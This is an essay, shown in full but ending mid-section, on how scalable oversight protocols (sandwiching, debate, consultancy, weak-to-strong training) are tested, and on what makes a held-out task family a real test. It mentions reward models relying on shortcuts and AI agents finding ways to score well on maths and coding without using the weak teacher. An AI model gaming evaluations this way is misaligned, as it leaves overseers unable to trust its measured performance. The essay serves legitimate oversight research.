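# What Makes a Held-Out Task Family Distinct in Tests of AI Oversight

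## How oversight is tested, and why some tasks are held out

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. Developers steer today's language models largely by having people rate outputs and reinforcing whatever rates well, which works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human could reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. The person or weaker model that has to judge such output is the *overseer*, and the fixed procedure the overseer follows to reach a judgment is a *protocol*.

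People most want oversight protocols for tasks whose right answers nobody knows, so nobody can tell whether the overseer judged those tasks well. Researchers therefore test protocols on tasks whose answers they already know and hide those answers (the *ground truth*) from the overseer. A good score shows that the protocol worked on those tasks. To find out whether it would work on others, researchers often set aside one or more groups of tasks, or *task families*, while they develop a method, and try the method on them only at the end. A *held-out family* is one that nobody has used to design, tune or train the thing under test. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so for now support for them rests on theory and on experiments of this kind.

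### Sandwiching

The usual experimental design dates from 2021, when Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, suggested practising oversight on existing models. One of her examples was medical advice. A model like GPT-3 had been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a great deal of outdated research and nonsense from the internet. The test would be whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. The design is called *sandwiching* because the model's ability sits between that of the lay people and that of the clinicians. The lay people stand in for anyone overseeing a system that surpasses human experts. The clinicians mark the result at the end, a check that won't be available for such a system.

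*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) worked out the proposal in detail before anyone had run such an experiment. It describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, non-experts use the technique under study to try to get reliable work out of the model, and stop once they are convinced they have succeeded. Experts then compare the result with what the same model does under their own careful supervision. The outer loop repeats the exercise with revised techniques and ends with a judgment of whether any technique of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do. The aim is a technique that lets people get the inner loop right on the first attempt, without feedback from the outer loop, across a wide range of tasks.

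That aim is why researchers hold tasks out. Each pass through the outer loop leaks some information about the right answers, and researchers keep whatever worked on the tasks they are using. After enough passes, a good score on those tasks may reflect the adjustments more than the quality of the technique. Only a task that played no part in the adjustments can simulate a first attempt.

Bowman and colleagues deliberately kept their own experiment modest. They used published answer keys in place of experts, and participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant, not retrain it. The questions came from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, not enough to read the story, while the model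 had the full text. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group because those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, better than the model, and the design requires a model that outperforms the participants.

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
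| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Plain conversation thus clearly beat both the people and the model, which somewhat surprised the researchers. One reason for caution is that participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which ways of questioning worked, something no overseer of a superhuman system could do. They seem to have learned little from this, since accuracy rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. It is more worrying that the combined vote was overconfident. When it reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

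A follow-up by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), *Confirmation bias*, had worse results. They gave 192 people questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, all picked to be hard for non-specialists. Each person got four questions, arranged so that the chatbot's own answer was right on exactly three. After talking with the chatbot, people scored 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

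Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the 2022 data and found that, on MMLU, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were *less* likely to answer correctly. This suggests that participants may have used their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. On exam questions, where most people know bits and pieces, this strategy can outperform both the person and the model alone, and it requires no skill at catching the model's mistakes. It stops helping once the model knows everything the overseer knows. The reanalysis was exploratory and can't prove that participants did this, but the explanation is plausible enough to make the original gains look less general.

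Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the people in the non-expert role steer a model as it drafts software requirements.

### Debate, consultancy and weak-to-strong training

Chatting with the model is about the simplest oversight protocol. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before an overseer. The hope is that lying becomes a losing strategy when an equally capable opponent can point out the lie. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests a version in which the experimenters assign an answer to each of two copies of a model, and the copies argue for three rounds. Another model, usually a weaker one, then reads the transcript and picks a side.

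In *consultancy*, a single AI system argues for an answer while the overseer asks it questions. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate, and had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the overseer, except that nobody has assigned the chatbot a side. *Open consultancy* is closer to that situation because the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. Kenton and colleagues found that overseers did better with debate than with consultancy on every task they tried, but clearly better than with no help only when the debaters could read a text that the overseer could not.

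These protocols try to improve the overseer's judgments. *Weak-to-strong training* takes poor judgments as given and tries to get a strong model to learn the right thing from them anyway. Burns and colleagues do it in three steps:

1. They train a small model on true answers, to serve as the weak teacher.
2. They have the teacher label fresh examples and train a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
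3. They train another copy of the large model on true answers, to see what it could have done with perfect supervision.

The student can outperform its teacher because it already has much of the relevant knowledge from its original training, and the labels only need to draw it out. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, Ansh Radhakrishnan argues that strengthening the overseer and learning better from a weak one are two approaches to the same problem. On this view, researchers should mix them freely and evaluate both by sandwiching.

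### Keeping score

The simplest measure is *overseer accuracy*, the share of questions on which the overseer ends up with the right answer. It is easy to misread because it can depend mostly on how often the AI system argues for the right answer. In Kenton and colleagues' open consultancy, the consultant chose the right side on 84% of the text questions where both parties had the same information. An overseer who always agreed with the consultant would therefore have scored 84% without checking anything. If the consultant were assigned the right and wrong sides equally often, the same overseer would score 50%.

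Weak-to-strong studies use the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues defined and later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has kept:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling score − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on true answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, then the student has closed 15 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative number. PGR becomes unstable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, one point in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. Every term in the ratio depends on true answers, so PGR can't be computed on the tasks that weak-to-strong training is ultimately for, which lack them.

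Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, think accuracy is the wrong target for comparing protocols. What matters for alignment, in their view, is whether a protocol rewards an AI system more for telling the truth than for deceiving the overseer. Their measure is the *agent score difference*. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the AI system arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one, and notes each time how much probability the overseer gives to the answer it argued for. Then:

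agent score difference = log(probability given to the true answer) − log(probability given to the false answer)

If the overseer believes the truthful system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. An overseer who agrees with everything gives probability 1 both times, so the difference is 0, which seems right for that kind of oversight.

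In a small trial on 100 school maths problems, using a squared-error version of the score with a maximum of 2, debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, an overseer working alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. Honesty had a much smaller advantage when the overseer questioned a single advocate, as in consultancy, than when the overseer worked alone. These figures are limited evidence because they come from a single overseer model and one kind of problem. The measure also relies on models lying when instructed to, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes current models can simulate misaligned behaviour reasonably well.

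### Held out from what?

Whichever measure a study uses, the claim that "it worked on held-out tasks" is incomplete unless the researchers say what they held the tasks out of. Generalization can mean at least three things here.

A task family can be new to a trained overseer, such as a reward model (a model trained to score outputs in place of a human judge) or a person who has had practice, if none of the overseer's training came from that family. Bowman and colleagues planned something like this for later participants, who would practise on a task other than the one used for evaluation.

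It can also be a property of a protocol's design, which includes the number of rounds, the wording of the instructions, and whether debaters may quote from a source. Researchers choose these details by looking at results on particular tasks. For debate between language models, those tasks came mostly from QuALITY until Kenton and colleagues adopted an existing set-up with minor changes and also ran it on maths, logic and science questions.

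The test may instead be of a research team's general method, which someone can apply to each new task family, retraining everything each time.

A task family can be held out from one stage of development and used heavily in another. For example, a team might train an overseer on debates about short stories and then test it on maths. If the team chose three rounds of debate because that number had worked well in earlier maths debates, maths is new to the overseer, but the protocol has already been fitted to it.

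Burns and colleagues checked their weak-to-strong methods against true answers many times while improving them, but kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks out of that process. This is a decent safeguard for the method, but their weak teachers learned from true answers on the same tasks they went on to teach. Radhakrishnan accepts this as a way to make a small model stand in for a human, who would know something about the task. That seems reasonable, but it means the result doesn't show how the methods would work with a teacher that has never seen an answer from the task family.

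In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 invent weak-to-strong methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and held out maths and coding to test those methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding.

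Maths and coding were held out from the search that produced the idea, but not from the teachers, since each dataset had a portion set aside for training its own teacher. They were only partly held out from the finished recipe, because the researchers allowed themselves to retune its numerical settings on the new datasets, though not to add or remove components. The team ran the search on chat data because AI agents had already found ways to do well on maths and coding without using the weak teacher at all.

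The chat figure has a different weakness. Its test examples were formally held out, but the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues concede that this in effect made the test set a validation set, the kind of data researchers use for tuning.

The 0.94 is still fairly good evidence against the most pressing doubt, that the idea worked only on one chat dataset. It is much weaker evidence that the idea would work on task families for which nobody has answers to train a teacher on. A familiar subject doesn't guarantee success either. When the team tried another of the agents' top ideas on chat preferences with a production-scale model, the gain was within the noise.

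Finding tasks that are new to a method is easy. There are plenty of labelled questions on law, medicine or chess, and a team can always add another subject. But if the reanalysis of the 2022 experiment is right, questions about which the overseers knew little overturned its result, and it hardly mattered that some of them were about Lojban. What besides being unseen makes a family of tasks a new test?

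## Why a new subject is often not a new test

A reward model can do well on a subject left out of its training without having learned what its trainers wanted. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* by testing reward models on 69 changes of task.

Developers can train a reward model only on tasks that people can judge, but they want to rely on it for tasks that people can't. Clymer and colleagues built pairs of datasets to imitate this situation, with one dataset in each pair for training the reward model and the other for testing it. In every example, the reward model receives an instruction and two responses and must pick the response that follows the instruction better, so guessing scores 50%. Most of the results come from LLaMA-30B, a long-outdated language model, trained on about 650 examples at a time.

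The pairs fall into two groups. The *extreme* shifts greatly change the subject, the language, the difficulty of the instruction or the quality of the responses. The *probing* shifts often change much less, and Clymer and colleagues designed each to catch a specific way a reward model might have learned the wrong thing. In one pair, for example, the better response is always the shorter one in training and always the longer one in the test.

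Their main score, *elicitation*, estimates what share of the test examples a reward model gets right, out of those it is capable of getting right:

elicitation = S / T

S is the reward model's accuracy on the test dataset after training on the other dataset. T is its accuracy after training on examples like the test examples, which is a rough ceiling. Unlike PGR, elicitation subtracts nothing from either number, so even random guessing scores 50% or more. Clymer and colleagues therefore also report a version that subtracts a baseline from S. The baseline has no training as a judge and always picks the response that is more predictable to the underlying language model, given the instruction.

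The reward models often did very well on the extreme shifts. One trained on Python programming tasks judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy and 87% elicitation. On a version of Python with altered syntax, elicitation was 96%. A model trained on easy Raven's matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles, reached 75% on much harder ones. From these results alone, most people would conclude that the reward models had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction.

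The probing shifts make that very hard to believe. A model trained on a mixture of general instructions and exam questions preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Models trained on a single subject mostly had trouble too:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) | Predictability baseline (%) | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Questions that many people get wrong | 59 | 41 | 94 |
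| Python | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42 | 18 | 95 |
| Maths | Instructions with a reward for disobeying | 46 | 48 | 92 |
| Raven's matrices | Puzzles that invite a common reasoning error | 13 | 37 | 100 |
| Raven's matrices | Prompts that invite flattery of the user | 94 | 52 | 97 |

The last row shows that reward models don't always fail under probing shifts. But the model trained on Python scored below chance when an instruction asked for a wrong answer, even though its training had seemed to carry over well to history.

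Instead, the models seem to have learned to imitate the predictability baseline. Across the 69 pairs, their accuracy correlated at 0.7 with the baseline's accuracy and at less than 0.07 with the ceiling. The second figure is weak evidence, because the ceiling was close to 100% on most pairs and so varied little. The comparison with the baseline is more informative. The trained model agreed with the baseline on 70% of test examples, slightly more than the 66% it got right.

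Clymer and colleagues don't claim to know why. If the models had only learned to prefer predictable text, they should have shared more mistakes with the baseline after training on data where predictable responses were usually right. That relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.2. After training on data where predictable responses were usually *wrong*, the models' accuracy no longer correlated with the baseline's, whereas a pure preference for or against predictability should have produced a negative correlation. Clymer and colleagues suggest, on what they call weak evidence, that the models may rely on features common in internet text, such as the manner of a helpful and agreeable person.

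Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones. They also shared more of their mistakes with the baseline. A team that tested only on new subjects would have seen steady progress as its models grew, and would have missed the lack of average improvement on the probing shifts. The models ranged only from about 3 to 30 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to current systems, but the gap between the two kinds of test is more likely to hold.

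### When a family is distinct

US history was a poor test of the Python-trained model because it could not distinguish between two explanations of the model's earlier success. The model could have learned to recognise when a response follows an instruction, or it could have preferred whatever a knowledgeable person on the internet might write. Either kind of model would do well on history, but only the first would do well on the science questions that ask for a wrong answer.

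A *rival explanation* is a way the method could have succeeded on earlier tests without tracking the truth in general. It usually involves a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with correct answers in the test data but does not make them correct. A held-out family is *distinct* when a rival explanation and the explanation under test predict different results on it.

A task family is therefore distinct only relative to some rival explanation. A small change can be enough, as with the wrong-answer questions, which use ordinary school science and alter only what the instruction asks for. Even a large change of subject achieves nothing if the shortcut works just as well on the new subject.

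A distinct family can also refute an explanation without establishing its rival. On the wrong-answer questions, a perfect judge of instruction-following would have scored close to 95%, and a model that always preferred the true answer would have scored near 0. The model actually scored 42%, which fits neither explanation but clearly counts against the idea that it had learned to judge instruction-following.

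The sandwiching experiments fit the same pattern. On the 2022 study's general exam questions, people would have beaten the chatbot either by catching its mistakes or by deferring to it whenever they didn't know the answer. On Recchia and colleagues' specialist questions, only catching mistakes should have worked, and the participants did not beat the chatbot. Contract law was a new test because participants could no longer rely on what they already knew, not because the subject was new.

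### Brown's pollen

This way of thinking about tests comes from the philosophy of science. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Schupbach asks why scientists are more convinced by a result when they can reproduce it by diverse means, and what "diverse" has to mean for this to make sense.

Brownian motion is one of the main examples. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that pollen grains of the wildflower *Clarkia pulchella* jiggled about in water. Their unusual shape might have explained the movement, so he tried other kinds of pollen, which moved too. Pollen might also have moved because of its role in reproduction, or because all living matter contains some vital force, so Brown tried powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, and saw the same motion. Others later changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century the physicist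 Jean Perrin could conclude that the movement came from within the fluid, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

Most of these experiments were very similar, and Brown often changed only the particles. On Schupbach's account they were still diverse in the relevant sense, because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. A new test adds support when the favoured hypothesis leads us to expect the same result again, while some rival that earlier tests have not ruled out leads us to expect a different one. Schupbach calls such a test *explanatorily discriminating*.

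Schupbach's examples come from the natural sciences and scientific modelling, so applying the account to task families in AI oversight is an extrapolation, though it seems a modest one. The repeated result is a good score, the task families are the means of detecting it, and the favoured hypothesis is that the method tracks the truth. A family that is distinct with regard to a rival hypothesis not yet ruled out is then an explanatorily discriminating test.

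Philosophers had more often tried to define diversity as some form of statistical independence. On one version, two tests are diverse if learning that one gave a misleading result doesn't change the probability that the other did. Schupbach objects that Brown's experiments, a model case of what scientists mean by diverse evidence, would fail this condition badly. They used the same liquid, the same way of suspending the particles and the same surroundings, so a fault in one experiment would have cast doubt on the others.

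Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, think that Schupbach gives up on independence too quickly. They show that if two results each support a hypothesis, and are independent of each other both if it is true and if it is false, then together they must support it more than either does alone. But they concede that researchers will often struggle to establish that these conditions hold. The conditions would rarely hold for task families. If a method relies on a shortcut, success on history makes success on geography more likely, because the shortcut causes both.

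The two sides agree on the point that matters most for held-out tasks, which is that using different materials or methods isn't enough. Stegenga and Menon describe how, in the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it under both electron and light microscopes, and in several species. Most biologists now think the mesosome was an artefact. The apparently varied evidence had depended on a shared technique for preparing the samples.

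Task families can also share a preparation step. In GENIES, ChatGPT wrote at least some of the responses in 57 of 68 datasets. For the extreme shifts, it was told to write bad responses that fail to follow the instruction but are hard to recognise as low quality. A reward model could in principle learn what ChatGPT's deliberate failures look like, which would help it on cooking as much as on code. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but adding another subject with responses from the same source would not have tested for it.

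### What a pass is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how much a distinct family can matter. Suppose there are two possible explanations of a method's earlier success. Either it tracks the truth or it relies on a known shortcut, and we think both equally likely. We then test it on a held-out family and it passes. The new odds are:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if truth-tracking) / P(pass if shortcut)

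If a family differs only in topic, a truth-tracking method might pass it with probability 0.9 and the shortcut with probability 0.85. If a family is distinct and somewhat harder, those probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.1. The numbers are invented, but the wider gap on the distinct family doesn't depend on their exact values.

| | New topic | Distinct family |
|---|---|---|
| P(pass if truth-tracking) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
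| P(pass if shortcut) | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Belief in truth-tracking before the test | 50% | 50% |
| Belief after a pass | 51% | 89% |
| Belief after a fail | 40% | 18% |

Passing the new topic adds about one percentage point. Even if every further topic were independent evidence, it would take 37 of them to match one pass on the distinct family. In practice it would take more, because a shortcut that has worked on ten topics will probably work on the eleventh.

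How good a test a family is depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. The distinct family can therefore be the better test even when the method is less likely to pass it, as in the example. A researcher who picks held-out tasks mainly to show that a method works will tend to look at the first probability and forget the second.

The table also suggests a reason to keep some new topics. Failing on a new topic changes belief by ten points, far more than passing does. Testing on new topics is therefore a reasonable way to look for problems, even though passing provides little evidence.

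The least reliable number in this calculation is P(pass if shortcut), which researchers usually have to guess. If the shortcut would pass the distinct family with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, a pass raises our estimate only to 67%. Sometimes researchers can run the shortcut to find out, as Clymer and colleagues did with their predictability baseline. It scored 18% on the questions asking for a wrong answer, so a high score there would have been strong evidence against a simple preference for predictable text. But it scored 87% on questions about personality traits, so a high score on that family would not have been such evidence, even though the family belongs to the probing group.

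With more than one rival, the order of tests starts to matter. In 1982 the philosopher Paul Horwich gave a formula for the case where the favoured hypothesis guarantees success. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, an earlier paper, takes it as a starting point. In terms of task families, it says:

P(truth-tracking after all passes) = P(T) / [P(T) + P(R1) × P(passes if R1) + P(R2) × P(passes if R2) + …]

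P(T) is our initial belief that the method tracks the truth, and P(R1), P(R2) and so on are our initial beliefs in the rivals. Suppose P(T) is 50% and there are two rivals at 25% each. If the method passes a family that only the first rival would fail, our belief that it tracks the truth rises from 50% to 67%. Passing a second family that only the first rival would fail adds nothing, however different its subject is. Passing a family that the second rival would fail raises our belief to nearly 100%, on the generous assumption that there are no other rivals.

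The formula also shows why it isn't worth ruling out implausible rivals. Ruling out a rival can raise the probability of truth-tracking by no more than the probability the rival had before the test. If the first rival had started at 2%, ruling it out would hardly have mattered.

However, two passes that each support an explanation can together count against it. Stegenga and Menon illustrate this with a murder in which half of the suspects come from La Jolla, California. The murderer has blond hair, as do 60% of the suspects from La Jolla and 40% of the others. The murderer also has type A blood, which occurs in the same percentages. Each clue on its own raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. Stegenga and Menon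 admit that the case is contrived. For held-out tests, it suggests asking how likely the whole pattern of results is under each explanation, rather than counting passes one at a time.

### Splitting by type of task or type of shift

Researchers have more often held out whole types of task than looked for distinct families. In an influential paper, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues trained a language model with 137 billion parameters on many tasks phrased as instructions, to see whether it would then follow instructions for new kinds of task. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and *natural language inference* (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Earlier work had often counted a task as unseen if its dataset was missing from training. Wei and colleagues required that every dataset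 in the same cluster be missing too, so they trained a separate model for each cluster they tested. The resulting models, called FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given worked examples.

Holding out whole clusters of tasks was a good test for the paper's purposes. The obvious rival explanation was that the model had just learned certain kinds of task during training. If so, it would have done poorly on a cluster left out of training, so the held-out clusters were distinct with respect to that explanation. Holding out single datasets would have given much weaker evidence.

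Even so, the cluster labels weren't enough to keep the training and test tasks distinct. Wei and colleagues also removed paraphrasing tasks from training when they tested natural language inference, and removed inference tasks when they tested paraphrasing, because they considered the two too similar. This was sensible, since a sentence and its paraphrase follow from each other. They made the decision by considering what a model could carry over from one cluster to the other, which would be a rival explanation for a good test result.

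Another rival explanation was that the improvement came entirely from training on many tasks, with the instructions contributing nothing. Testing on new task clusters couldn't settle this, because both explanations predict an improvement there. Wei and colleagues instead trained versions of the model without the instructions, and these did substantially worse. Testing some rival explanations requires changing the training rather than adding another held-out family.

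A more systematic alternative is to classify tests by what changes between training and testing. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers on how language systems generalize. It sorts their 619 experiments by motivation, type of generalization, type of data shift, source of the shift, and the stage of development at which the shift occurs.

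Their types of shift rest on a simple decomposition. If x is the input and y the correct output, then:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right output for any given input stays the same. In a *label shift*, the inputs stay the same but the right outputs change. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. In a *full shift*, both change. They add a category for experiments that involve several shifts and another, *assumed shift*, for those where the researchers assume that the test data differ from the training data without checking or citing evidence.

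That last label should be used more widely, because many developers don't publish what their models trained on, and outsiders often can't tell whether a supposedly new task is new. Tests of oversight have a similar problem. The Python model's training as a judge included no US history, but LLaMA-30B had surely been trained on plenty of history before that. A "new subject" is often new only to the last and smallest stage of training, which may partly explain why models handle a change of subject so easily.

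The taxonomy is useful for describing precisely what changed, but not for predicting whether a particular shortcut would survive the change. If the reward model's task is to judge which response better follows the instruction, moving from Python to US history is a covariate shift. So is moving from Python to science questions that ask for a wrong answer, because the better response still depends on the instruction in the same way. Both tests get the same label, yet the model did well on one and failed the other. Measuring the statistical distance between the datasets wouldn't help either, unless that distance were related to the shortcut.

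"New domain" is an even looser description. Hupkes and colleagues note that "domain" has no precise definition, and that researchers use the word for differences in topic, style, genre and formality. Their category of *robustness* tests comes close to the idea of a distinct family. These tests check whether a model has picked up accidental patterns in its training data. In some well-known datasets for natural language inference, for example, a model could often predict that two sentences contradict each other from a negation in the second, without reading the first. A test set where negation no longer predicts contradiction is distinct with regard to that shortcut, even if the subject matter is identical.

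### Rivals nobody has thought of

An obvious objection is that nobody can list every rival. Researchers can design a family to catch the shortcuts they know about, but the most dangerous shortcut may be one nobody has thought of. Schupbach, in criticising Horwich's formula, points out that it assumes a complete list.

In the later paper, Schupbach drops this assumption. The possibilities are now the favoured hypothesis, one named rival, and a catch-all that contains everything else. Suppose the favoured hypothesis makes a pass almost certain and the named rival makes it almost impossible. Write E for the earlier results and C for the catch-all. Then:

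P(T after the new pass) / P(T before it) ≈ [P(T)P(E | T) + P(R)P(E | R) + P(C)P(E | C)] / [P(T)P(E | T) + P(C)P(E and new pass | C)]

The top line has a term for the named rival that the bottom line lacks. The catch-all's term can't be larger on the bottom than on the top, because E together with a new pass can't be more probable than E alone. So the ratio is greater than 1, and belief in the favoured hypothesis goes up whatever the unlisted rivals are.

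This answers the objection, but how much we learn depends on the size of the catch-all. Suppose that after some earlier successes we assign 40% probability to truth-tracking, 40% to a known shortcut and 20% to explanations nobody has thought of. The method then passes a distinct family that truth-tracking would pass with probability 0.8 and the known shortcut with probability 0.1. If the unlisted explanations also had a 0.1 probability of passing, belief in truth-tracking rises from 40% to 84%. If they were certain to pass, it still rises, but only to 57%.

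The guarantee can fail when the catch-all is large. Schupbach's result requires that the favoured hypothesis make a pass almost certain, and a pass probability of 0.8 isn't that high. If someone starts with 10% on truth-tracking, 10% on the known shortcut and 80% on unlisted explanations that all make a pass certain, a pass slightly lowers their belief in truth-tracking, to 9%. This case is extreme, but it describes someone who thinks a capable system would find some way to look good on any test. Ruling out one shortcut shouldn't make that person much more confident in truth-tracking.

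Testing on a wide variety of subjects, without considering rivals, does catch some failures and might expose the unknown shortcut. Clymer and colleagues selected 15 pairs for their final benchmark partly because models generalized badly on them, and nine of the 15 came from the extreme group, which they had not aimed at any particular failure. For instance, a model trained on Raven's matrices was only slightly better than the predictability baseline on US history, which the Python model had handled well.

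But testing on varied subjects doesn't solve the problem of shortcuts nobody has thought of. If nobody knows what the shortcut might be, nobody can say whether it would fail on the new subject, so a pass is hard to interpret. A pass on a distinct family at least rules out a specific shortcut. Using both kinds of test is probably sensible, giving weight to the broad tests mainly when they turn up a failure.

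Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, makes a different case for variety. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder, and everyone questioned names the same suspect. They can't all be witnesses, so that can't be why they agree. But the more people agree, the more likely it is that the real witness is among them. Similarly, a large and varied set of task families might be reassuring because at least one of them probably resembles the tasks we care about. As Harris says of scientific models, this works only if we have some idea of the range of possibilities and how well our sample covers it. A hundred families of multiple-choice questions would cover very little of what an overseer of advanced AI would have to judge.

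Harris mainly wants to limit the scope of Schupbach's account. Harris thinks it works well for direct experiments like Brown's, where the hypothesis would itself explain the results, but less well when scientists find a result in several models and want to conclude that it holds in the world. If several models of an epidemic all show that some measure would end it, the fact that the measure really works can't by itself explain why the models agree. The explanation also requires that the models are good enough for the question, and not by luck.

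Tests of oversight are used to support two claims. The first is that the overseer can recognise the truth. When an overseer judges well on a held-out family with known answers, this ability would directly explain the score, much as moving molecules explain the jiggling of pollen. Schupbach's account and the definition of "distinct" both seem to fit this claim. The second is that the same protocol would work on questions nobody can check. That claim explains scores on known questions only if the two kinds of question are alike in the relevant ways, and a pass on a distinct family doesn't show that they are.

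Harris credits Ryan O'Loughlin with the further criticism that climate models differ in so many ways at once that their agreement doesn't eliminate any particular rival explanation. Held-out families often have the same problem. A new family may differ from the old ones in subject, length, difficulty and the source of its wrong answers, so if the method fails, researchers will find it hard to tell which difference was responsible. A pass is easier to interpret because it counts against every shortcut that would have failed on that family, whichever difference would have caused the failure. But researchers need to have worked out beforehand which shortcuts those are. When a family differs in only one respect, as the wrong-answer science questions do, both outcomes are easy to interpret.

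The definition of "distinct" covers what a good held-out family must do, but not what such a family looks like or where to find one. The philosopher Branden Fitelson similarly complained that Horwich had described the effects of diverse evidence without saying what diverse evidence is. To find a distinct family, a researcher has to look at the features of tasks that make shortcuts work. The sandwiching experiments suggest that one of these features is how hard the answers are to check.

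## How hard the answers are to check

Solving a task and checking an answer to it can differ greatly in difficulty. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply the proposed factors together. Checking the answer to a factual question takes much the same knowledge as answering it. Someone who doesn't know when a minor poet was born can't tell whether 1841 is right just by looking at it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study that found no advantage for checking over answering on one set of factual questions, at least with the model Qwen-2, and another that found cases where models produced answers better than they checked them.

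Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, even where nobody can prove the answer correct. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had small language models write several short stories and pick the best by comparing them in pairs. A stronger model preferred the chosen story to an unselected one more than half the time, even when there were only two to choose from. How strongly this result supports the claim for fiction depends on how far one trusts the stronger model's judgment of stories.

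Because an overseer only has to check answers, a family of harder questions may not be a new test for it, while easy questions may test it severely if their answers are hard to check.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

An overseer can go wrong by rejecting a right answer or by accepting a wrong one. The *acceptance rate* is the share of right answers that the overseer accepts, and the *rejection rate* is the share of wrong answers that the overseer rejects. Machine-learning papers usually call them the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Overseer accuracy mixes the two:

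accuracy = (share of answers that are right × acceptance rate) + (share that are wrong × rejection rate)

*Balanced accuracy*, the plain average of the two rates, is 50% for an overseer who accepts everything, however often the AI system is right.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for 15 language models, including GPT-4o. Each model answered each of about 4,400 questions in maths, college-level knowledge and verbal reasoning 64 times, then judged a sample of all the models' answers without an answer key. The paper measured a question's difficulty by the share of attempts that got it right, averaged over the models.

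The overseers accepted more of the right answers on easier questions, but their rejection rates for wrong answers showed no clear trend. This is probably because an overseer often works out its own answer and compares it with the one it is checking. On a hard question, its own answer is often wrong, so it rejects a right one. Among GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard questions, 39.1% involved this kind of mistake.

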